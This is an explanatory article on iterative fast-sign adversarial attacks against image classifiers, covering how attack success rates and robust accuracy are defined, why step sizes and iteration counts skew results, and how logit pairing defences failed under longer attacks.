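# Measuring model robustness with iterative fast-sign attacks, and comparing attack success rates

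## How the iterative fast-sign attack works and what its success rate measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that classifies photographs, and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013, but training still cannot eliminate them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a typical case, in which a network with ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When an attacker can shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the network classifies none of them correctly.

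The iterative fast-sign attack is a common way of making adversarial examples. It changes the input in small steps, each along the sign of a gradient, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Researchers run it on a set of test images and report the share on which it succeeds as the attack success rate. This rate depends on how they set up the attack and which images they count, as well as on the model's robustness, so a low rate alone does not show that a model is robust.

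Adding random noise to images and checking for errors is a simpler test, but it misses too many failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers are therefore interested in attacks, which search for failures deliberately.

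### What the attacker knows and may change

The attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to compute the gradients that the attack uses. Researchers call this white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term to include access to the network's architecture, its weights and any defence around it. Real attackers often have less access, but Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption on the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

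A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Here, "pixel" means one such number, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixels. The fast-sign attack measures a change to the image by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Under a perturbation limit ε, the attack can change every pixel by up to ε at once. Some papers give ε on the 0-to-255 scale of image files and others as a fraction of that range, so 8, 8/255 and 0.031 all describe the same limit. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of limit is a poor match for real threats, but they keep it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

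For each image, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the true class's probability. If the first class is the true one in this example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41.

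Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The loss can rise without causing an error. With ten classes, the model is always wrong when it gives the true class a probability below 0.1, because some other class must then have a higher one. It is always right when that probability is above 0.5, and between the two values it can be right or wrong.

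### The single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Their idea was to treat the loss near the original image as if it were linear. Write x for the image, δ for the change to it, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Then

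L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Since the limit applies to each pixel separately, the pixels do not compete for a shared allowance, and the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. So the best change, and the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for it, are

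δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, the gradient's signs are (+, −), so the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1), for a predicted gain of 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. Moving along the gradient itself, scaled so that the larger entry reaches the limit, would add (0.1, −0.033) and gain only 0.33, because the second pixel would change by only a third of the allowed amount. Choosing signs at random does worse still on average, since the four possible sign patterns give gains of 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, which average to zero.

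The gain also grows with the number of pixels, even when ε stays the same. If the entries of the gradient have an average absolute value of m, the predicted gain for n pixels is εmn. Thousands of changes that are each too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

For logistic regression, a classifier with a single linear layer, the method finds the worst possible change exactly, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in the permitted region. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Deep networks are not linear, so the single step gives only a good guess at the worst change.

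### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the step, with a smaller size, and computed a new gradient each time. One run of the attack goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, with the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
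4. Clip the result. Any pixel more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the limit, and any pixel outside the valid range (0 to 255) goes back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of T iterations.

In one line, with x₀ = x:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

A small extension of the two-pixel example shows what the repetition buys. Suppose the loss rises by 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 30δ₁δ₂. At the original image the gradient is still (3, −1), but the last term bends the surface. The full single step to (0.1, −0.1) now gains 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1, a quarter of what the linear formula promised. The iterative attack with α = 0.06 does this instead:

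| Iteration | Gradient before the step | Change to the image after clipping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (0.06, −0.06) | 0.13 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.30 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0.10, 0.06) | 0.42 |
| 4 | (4.8, 2) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.50 |

After one step, the sign for the second pixel flips, so the attack reverses direction on that pixel. It ends at 0.50, the highest value within the limit. If it had stopped after two iterations, the result would have been 0.30, so the step size and the number of iterations affect how strong the attack is. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate of robustness sometimes takes thousands of iterations.

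Kurakin and colleagues called this method the basic iterative method (BIM), and other papers call it I-FGSM or IFGS. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described it as projected gradient descent (PGD). Under the maximum norm, the projection is the clipping in step 4. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit instead of from the original image. Carlini and colleagues note that BIM and PGD are otherwise nearly identical, so running both adds little information.

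A random start matters because the attack uses only the slope of the loss at its current point. If the loss surface around the original image is flat, or slopes toward a minor peak, every run from there ends with the same weak result. With random starts, a researcher can run the attack r times on each image and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found final losses so similar that they conjectured no other gradient-based method would do much better. But for some other models, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found images on which the attack succeeded only from a lucky starting point.

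Mądry and colleagues also used the attack to defend networks through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the current network at every stage and teaches it to classify them correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) shows how this differs from standard training, which uses no such examples, by recording the step at which each image is first misclassified during a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1. For the model with standard training, failures cluster right after the first update. For a model adversarially trained at ε = 0.1, they are spread across the run, and for one trained at ε = 0.2, many images stay correctly classified through all 20 steps.

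### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class beforehand and tries to make the model choose it. The procedure is the same except that the attacker computes the loss as if the chosen class were the true one, and subtracts the sign of its gradient instead of adding it, to lower that loss.

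Many classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, are very similar, and making a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another does not show much. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose a target class for each image, the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

Targeted and untargeted success rates are not interchangeable, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse. The targeted goal is therefore harder for the attacker. For a defender, as Athalye and colleagues point out, resistance to untargeted attacks is harder to claim. The extra difficulty of targeting in practice seems to depend on image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attack at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They found that forcing a chosen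 class took modestly more distortion, and that the difference shrank as the images grew. However, they measured distortion by mean squared error, not the maximum norm.

Some evaluations combine targeted and untargeted attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, let an attack steer toward a chosen class but count any misclassification along the way as a success. The target only guides the search, so the score is an untargeted success rate.

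### Success rate and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. The two rates don't always sum to 100%, because no model classifies every clean image correctly, and papers differ in how they count the images that the model got wrong before the attack.

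Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave them out. They compute the success rate only over images that the model classified correctly to begin with, which gives a simple conversion:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Mosbach and colleagues tested several networks on 1,000 images each. One adversarially trained network classified 370 images correctly without an attack and 165 under the strongest attack. Assuming that the attack corrected no image by accident, it made the network misclassify 205 of the 370, a success rate of 55.4%. Multiplying the accuracy without an attack by one minus the success rate gives the robust accuracy: 0.370 × (1 − 0.554) = 0.165.

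*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole dataset. Any image that the model gets wrong at the end counts as a success, including the 630 it got wrong at the start, so the same experiment yields 83.5%. *RobustBlack* (2024) defines the rate as the share of images whose predicted class changes. An image that moves from one wrong class to another adds to this rate without changing the model's accuracy. The two accuracies therefore only place the rate between 20.5%, if only the 205 broken images changed class, and 83.5%, if all 630 images that were wrong at the start changed class as well.

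| What counts as a success | Used by | Result for the same 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before, wrong after; share of the 370 correct images | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | 55.4% |
| Wrong after; share of all 1,000 | Cinà and colleagues | 83.5% |
| Prediction changed; share of all 1,000 | *RobustBlack* | between 20.5% and 83.5% |

The choice can also change how two models compare. A second network from the same experiment, trained the same way but without an extra penalty term, classified 412 images correctly before the attack and 163 after it. The two networks' robust accuracy differs by two images. Over initially correct images, the attack's success rate is 60.4% on the second network and 55.4% on the first, but this gap comes almost entirely from the difference in clean accuracy.

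The two ways of calculating success rate can rank models in opposite orders when their accuracies before the attack differ more. Suppose the attack lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 45% and model B's from 60% to 36%. Counting only the images each model initially classified correctly, the attack succeeds on 50% for A and 40% for B, so B seems more robust. Counting all images, the rates are 55% for A and 64% for B, so A seems more robust. Both calculations are valid, but the first measures how often the attack makes a correct answer wrong, and the second measures how often the model is wrong under attack. Readers can't tell which one a paper means if it reports only "attack success rate".

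A success rate estimated from accuracy before and after an attack can also be too low. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared estimates based on the relative drop in accuracy with exact counts for 36 models and 19 attacks. The estimates were too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because some images that a model had first got wrong were classified correctly after the alteration, which raised the accuracy after the attack. The attacks used masks, noise and style changes rather than gradients, so the size of the error may differ for fast-sign attacks. Attacking only the images the model first got right, and counting the others as wrong, avoids the problem.

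### Why the result is only an upper bound

Researchers would like to know a model's true robust accuracy, which Salvatore and colleagues define as the share of test images for which *no* change within the limit leads to a wrong answer. Computing it means ruling out a wrong answer at every point in a box with thousands of dimensions. *RobustBlack* notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Nobody expects a method that solves it efficiently in general, so researchers use attacks instead.

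A successful attack produces an altered image that lies within the limit and that the model misclassifies, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists the failure of an attack and adversarial robustness as separate properties. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, concludes that authors should report failed attacks together with the search procedure and should not present them as evidence of robustness.

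The images that survive an attack include the truly robust ones and any for which the attack missed an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low. Of the 1,000 images in the example above, at most 165 are robust at that limit, and possibly none are.

Scionis and colleagues point out that the result of a single attack cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. Testing more images reduces the sampling error, but the attack will still miss the same kinds of adversarial examples. Adding a different attack helps because it may find some of those examples. If researchers count an image as broken whenever any attack breaks it, each added attack either lowers the measured robust accuracy, bringing it closer to the true value, or leaves it unchanged.

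The worst cases come from gradient masking, where the model's gradients misdirect or stall the attack even though adversarial examples exist within the limit. In the simplest case, the gradient is exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack does not change the pixels. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks that were trained on voting data and not designed to resist attacks. Researchers have tests that can detect gradient masking, but high robust accuracy alone does not reveal it.

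Certification methods prove that no adversarial example lies within the limit around a given image, and the share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues observed in 2018 that these bounds were usually too low to be useful unless the model had been trained specifically to raise them. Many of the models that people want to compare were not trained this way.

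A model that scores 30% under attack is not necessarily more robust than one that scores 20%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the attack may have worked better on the second model. A score is certain to be exact only when the attack breaks every test image, because the true robust accuracy on those images is then also zero. This happened to the network of Salvatore and colleagues at ε = 8/255, and it often happens to models with standard training. But models that all score zero at that limit cannot be ranked by their scores. Differences appear only at smaller limits, where some images survive and the scores again depend partly on the attack's weaknesses.

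## The first iterative attack on Inception v3 and its rule for choosing steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method in a paper mainly about whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. Before printing any images, they compared three attacks on digital ones. They attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier with standard training, using all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and perturbation limits from ε = 2 to ε = 128.

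Their iterative attacks used a step size of α = 1. They set the number of iterations by the rule T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which gives:

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Iterations (T) | Steps to spare after reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule heuristically. They wanted enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the permitted region, but few enough to keep the amount of computation manageable. This leaves little room for changes of direction. Each step the wrong way uses up two steps, because the pixel has to undo it, so at ε = 16 a pixel can go the wrong way only twice and still finish at the limit. A pixel that goes straight to the wrong limit has four steps left to cover the distance of 32 to the other one.

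### What the three attacks achieved

The single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest limit (ε). Larger limits made little difference until ε = 32, and then accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues explain that changes this large destroy the picture's content, so people can't recognise it either. The basic iterative attack beat the single-step attack when ε was below 48, but stopped improving after that. The third attack, which steers each image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, made the network misclassify most images even at small limits.

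The paper shows these results only as a graph. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives exact figures for limits up to 16, with the same step size and rule for T. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3, trained in the standard way, under each attack.

| ε | Single step | Basic iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
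|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

(The single-step figures come from a separate training run, with an accuracy of 76.8% before the attack instead of 78.3%.)

The two iterative attacks differ only in their loss, yet at ε = 16 the basic attack leaves the network with 25.9% accuracy and the targeted attack leaves it with 0.7%. The basic attack therefore failed on about a quarter of all images, even though adversarial examples existed for nearly all of them. This is surprising because the basic attack is untargeted, which should make success easier. Anyone using only its result would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at 26%, when it was below 1%.

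The basic attack at ε = 16 usually either pushed the true class out of the network's top five predictions or left it in first place. The true class remained in the top five for 28.8% of images and in first place for 25.9%.

Later papers report much higher success rates for the same kind of attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports a rate near 100% on Inception v3 at ε = 16, with only 10 iterations. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) gives 100.0% for the iterative attack in this setting and 67.3% for the single step. In a smaller test on 1,000 images, Kurakin and colleagues had measured error rates of 78% and 65% for these two attacks. The single-step figures nearly agree, so the difference probably comes from how the iterative attacks were set up, not from the networks. The step size may be the cause, since *Fast Gradient Non-sign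 Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the iterative attack with α = ε/T, which would be 1.6 here instead of 1. But none of these papers tests that explanation, and a difference in the code could also be responsible.

### How far the steps can reach

Each iteration moves a pixel by at most α, so after T iterations it can be at most αT from where it started. When the attack starts from the original image, the limit it actually tests is the smaller of ε and αT. With α = 1 and T = 5, an evaluation reported at ε = 8 tests only ε = 5. A random start lets a pixel end a little farther from its original value, because it can begin some distance away, but the pixel still can't move more than 5 from its starting point.

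Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, encountered this problem with a small neural network that detects malicious network traffic. Its inputs are 43 numerical features, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. In an earlier study, their ten-step attack was weaker than the single step, and reviewers asked why. They then repeated the attack with five step sizes and averaged the network's accuracy over limits from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

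| Attack | Furthest reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | every limit | 0.713 |
| Ten steps, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| Ten steps, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| Ten steps, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| Ten steps, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| Ten steps, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The iterative attack beats the single-step attack only when its ten steps can reach the largest perturbation limit, 0.30. With the original step size, α = 0.01, the attack could not reach six of the nine nonzero limits.

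Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame clipping at small limits and think the effect is specific to tabular data on this scale. This seems wrong. Clipping can't stop the attack from reaching the limit, because it puts any feature that overshoots exactly on the limit. They also treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, when the total is 0.10. The same arithmetic holds for images. Their recommendation to set α to ε/T separately for each limit is sound, though, because it always makes the limit reachable.

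An attack can reach the limit before the search has converged. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated a published test of a group of networks that vote together, with ε = 0.031, α = 0.003 and T = 10. Ten steps cover almost the whole limit, but robust accuracy was 48% after 10 iterations and 0% after 100. Carlini and colleagues, a group that included Kurakin and Goodfellow, wrote in 2019 that attacks at ε = 8 with α = 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, while the 2016 rule allows only 10. The group suggests doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate still rises.

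### Overshooting

A sign step changes a pixel by the same amount no matter how close the pixel is to its best value. Without clipping, the pixel can only take values spaced α apart, and the best value may lie between two of them.

In a one-pixel example, the perturbation δ starts at 0, with ε = 8 and the loss −(δ − 3)², which has its only peak at δ = 3. The gradient is positive below 3, so the attack increases δ there, and it is negative above 3, so the attack decreases δ. With α = 1, δ reaches the peak after three steps and stays there because the gradient is zero. With α = 2, δ ends up alternating between 2 and 4, and with α = 5 it alternates between 0 and 5, so more iterations don't bring it to the peak in either case.

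This seems to favour small steps, but a loss with two peaks can favour large ones. For example, if the loss is the larger of 1 − (δ − 1)² and 4 − (δ − 5)², it has a low peak at δ = 1 and a high one at δ = 5, with a valley between them. The smallest step takes the pixel to the low peak, where it gets stuck, while the largest step crosses the valley to the high peak.

| α | One peak: values of δ | Highest loss | Two peaks: values of δ | Highest loss |
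|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, … | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 4, … | −1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | −4 | 0, 5, 5, 5, … | 4 |

The step of 5 is the worst choice for the first loss and the best for the second. Testing two models with the same α can therefore make one look more robust than it is if their losses have different shapes. Researchers can try several step sizes, or use later attacks that adjust the step size automatically.

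Clipping and random starts both shift the grid. With α = 5 and ε = 8, if a pixel at 5 takes another step up, clipping stops it at 8. A step back then takes it to 3, which it could not have reached from 0 without clipping.

### Counting success at any step or only at the last

Suppose the model in the one-peak example is wrong whenever the loss is above −5. With α = 5, the pixel alternates between δ = 5, where the loss is −4 and the model is wrong, and δ = 0, where the loss is −9 and the model is right. If the researcher checks only the final image, the attack succeeds with 9 iterations and fails with 10, but it succeeds both times if she checks the image after every step.

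Checking every step fits the definition of robust accuracy better, because any adversarial example within the limit counts. It also means running the same attack for longer cannot lower its success rate.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. In their reruns of two published evaluations, this happened on 23% and 33% of the images. Both models had defences that made the loss very uneven. One of them also transformed each image at random before classifying it, so some of the early successes may have been luck. The problem did not appear when they ran the attack for 100 iterations on a network with standard training, because it succeeded on every image. The problem is more likely to matter for such networks when the perturbation limit is small.

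### What the sign leaves out

The sign of the gradient keeps the direction in which each pixel should move but discards how much that pixel matters. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of discarding this information in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples for each of four kinds of update, using ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with standard training. Two of the updates used the cross-entropy loss, one with the sign of the gradient and one with the gradient itself. Of the other two, one used the target class's logit alone and the other used it together with the logit of its closest rival.

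The first test multiplied every update by the same constant. The second rescaled each update so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total at every step. The table gives the average number of iterations before the network predicted the target class.

| Update | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
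| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Target logit and its closest rival | 126 | 95 |

The sign attack was the fastest in the first test and the slowest in the second. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that it seemed fast only because taking the sign makes the update much larger.

The two-pixel gradient from the previous section, (3, −1), shows why the sign is inefficient when the total change is fixed. Suppose that each step may change the two pixels by 4 small units in total. The sign attack splits them equally, as (2, −2), and the linear approximation predicts a gain of 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. The gradient itself splits them as (3, −1), for a gain of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. For n pixels, the gradient's advantage is

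n(g₁² + … + gₙ²) / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)²

which is 20/16 = 1.25 in this example. The ratio is 1 when all the entries of the gradient are equally large, and it grows when a few pixels matter much more than the rest. It also equals 1/cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and its sign. Cheng and colleagues use this angle to explain why sign attacks can miss a peak. In their example, the gradient (0.5, 0.1) becomes (1, 1), which turns the step by 33.7 degrees and gives a ratio of 1.44.

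However, the perturbation limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so changing the less important pixels less would not allow the attack to change the others more. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the sign attack produced much smaller changes in the maximum norm than the other attacks. Their result shows that the sign attack uses the total change inefficiently, not that it is weak at a given ε.

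*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared steps along the gradient with steps along its sign under the maximum norm, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and tuning the step size for each attack. After one step, robust accuracy was 58.74% under the gradient attack and 65.51% under the sign attack, although the sign attack had started from a random point and the gradient attack from the original image. By the fourth step the sign attack was the stronger of the two, and after seven steps robust accuracy was 43.19% under the sign attack and 44.54% under the gradient attack. By then the sign attack had moved 86.9% of pixels to the limit, and the gradient attack only 59.1%.

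Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gradient's poor performance to clipping. If a large gradient pushes a pixel far past the limit, clipping erases the excess, and a weak gradient in the opposite direction can move the pixel off the limit at the next step. They therefore kept an unclipped running total for each pixel and clipped only the copy of the image given to the network. With a limit of 8, a pixel whose running total is 20 then stays at the limit until opposing gradients have cancelled the other 12. This version reached 42.88% after seven steps, slightly better than the sign attack.

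## Logit pairing defences that failed under longer attacks

An attack can have enough steps to reach the perturbation limit and still stop far short of the worst image within that limit. For example, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three related defences and reported high accuracy under the iterative attack. Later that year, two other groups ran the attack for longer, and most of the reported robustness disappeared.

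### The three defences

Each defence adds a penalty on the logits to the training loss. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares the logits for a clean image x with those for an adversarial version x′. Adversarial training already teaches the network to give both images the same label, and ALP also pushes it to give them the same logits. With z(x) for the logits of x and λ for the strength of the penalty, the network minimises

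training loss + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

If the logits are (5, 1, 0) for the clean image and (2, 3, 0) for the adversarial one, the squared distance is 3² + 2² + 0² = 13.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) uses the same formula, but x and x′ are two unaltered training images picked at random, usually from different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it only to measure the effect of the pairing penalty alone, and its high scores surprised them. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising logit size directly, which they called logit squeezing. For the clean image above, the squared size of its logits is 5² + 1² + 0² = 26.

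Of the three defences, only ALP uses adversarial examples in training. Adversarial training with a k-step attack takes roughly k times as long as standard training, and on ImageNet it took Kannan and colleagues about six days on 53 machines. Clean pairing and squeezing add almost no computation because they use ordinary images with random noise.

The table shows some of their results, with adversarial training for comparison. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

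| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy under attack | Adversarial training | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 93.2% | 40 |
| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 39.1% | 44.4% | 10 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 3.9% | at most 10 |

On ImageNet, a network with standard training scored 0.7%. If these figures were right, ALP was by far the best defence on ImageNet, and the two methods that needed little compute performed nearly as well as adversarial training on the smaller datasets.

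### From 27.9% to 0.6% on ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ALP network that Kannan and colleagues released with their code. They kept the original limit of ε = 16/255 and chose a random target class for each image. The released evaluation code ran the attack for 20 steps by default, and accuracy fell significantly when they ran it for 100 steps. They then wrote their own version and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps.

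The network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly under this attack. It assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class and the remaining 0.8% to other wrong classes. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

However, the two figures, 27.9% and 0.6%, come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result in private correspondence, but said their own figures came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% was for an Inception v3, while the released model was a residual network. So Engstrom and colleagues showed that the released model had almost no robustness, but not what a longer attack would do to the original one.

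The original evaluation can't settle that either. It used at most 10 steps of at most 2 each, and a pixel needs eight steps of size 2 to reach a limit of 16. That left at most two spare steps, so the attack had little chance to correct a step in the wrong direction.

Engstrom and colleagues also looked at why the default attack had done so badly. They plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern. Around some images, the ALP network's loss surface was bumpier than that of a network with standard training, and lower close to the image. They then tracked the loss at each step of the attack. The attack generally needed more steps on the ALP network but still succeeded, and at ε = 16/255 both networks had an accuracy of roughly 0%.

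Adversarial training later did much better on ImageNet than the 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues had measured. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-152, with and without extra layers that smooth the network's internal features:

| Attack steps | ResNet-152 | With denoising layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 39.2% | 42.6% |

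The attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so it had probably nearly converged. The 10-step test overstated the accuracy of both networks by about 13 points, but it measured the difference between them almost correctly. The short attack distorted the comparison more in the ALP case because the ALP network slowed the attack much more than its comparison network did.

### The same models under different attack settings

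Mosbach and colleagues tested all three defences on smaller datasets. Kannan and colleagues had not released any models for clean pairing or squeezing, so Mosbach's group trained its own. They attacked 1,000 test images per dataset with three settings of PGD, the iterative attack with a random start. They also used SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs on randomly shifted copies of the image instead of computing gradients.

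The tables show accuracy after the attacks. The ALP network in the tables was trained with a classification loss on clean images only, but its logit pairing penalty still used adversarial images.

**MNIST, ε = 76.5**

| Model | No attack | SPSA | PGD: α = 2.55, T = 40, r = 1 | PGD: α = 50, T = 200, r = 1 | PGD: α = 50, T = 200, r = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
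| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

**CIFAR-10, ε = 16**

| Model | No attack | SPSA | PGD: α = 2, T = 10, r = 1 | PGD: α = 4, T = 400, r = 1 | PGD: α = 4, T = 400, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
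| Standard training | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 13.6% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 71.5% | 16.3% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 11.8% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The first PGD column in each table uses the default settings. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under the default attack, 39.0% with more and larger steps, and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts added. The default attack could already reach the perturbation limit, since 40 steps of 2.55 cover 102 against a limit of 76.5 on MNIST, and ten steps of 2 cover 20 against a limit of 16 on CIFAR-10. But it often ended up in the wrong part of the permitted region.

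The step size and the number of iterations both change between the first two PGD columns, so the tables can't show how much each contributed to the fall from 70.6% to 39.0%. Only the number of restarts changes between the last two columns, so the further fall to 5.0% is due to restarts.

Mosbach and colleagues chose the stronger settings by grid search, running the attack with every combination of several step sizes and several numbers of iterations. On MNIST, larger steps and more iterations worked better than the defaults. A step of 50 is large enough to take a pixel across the whole permitted range of 153 in just over three steps. Such a large step probably helps because the loss surfaces of the clean-pairing and squeezing models have many small peaks, which it can jump over, as in the two-peak example in the previous section.

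The best attack settings can differ from model to model. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on default settings, because defaults tuned only on existing defences may work badly against a new one.

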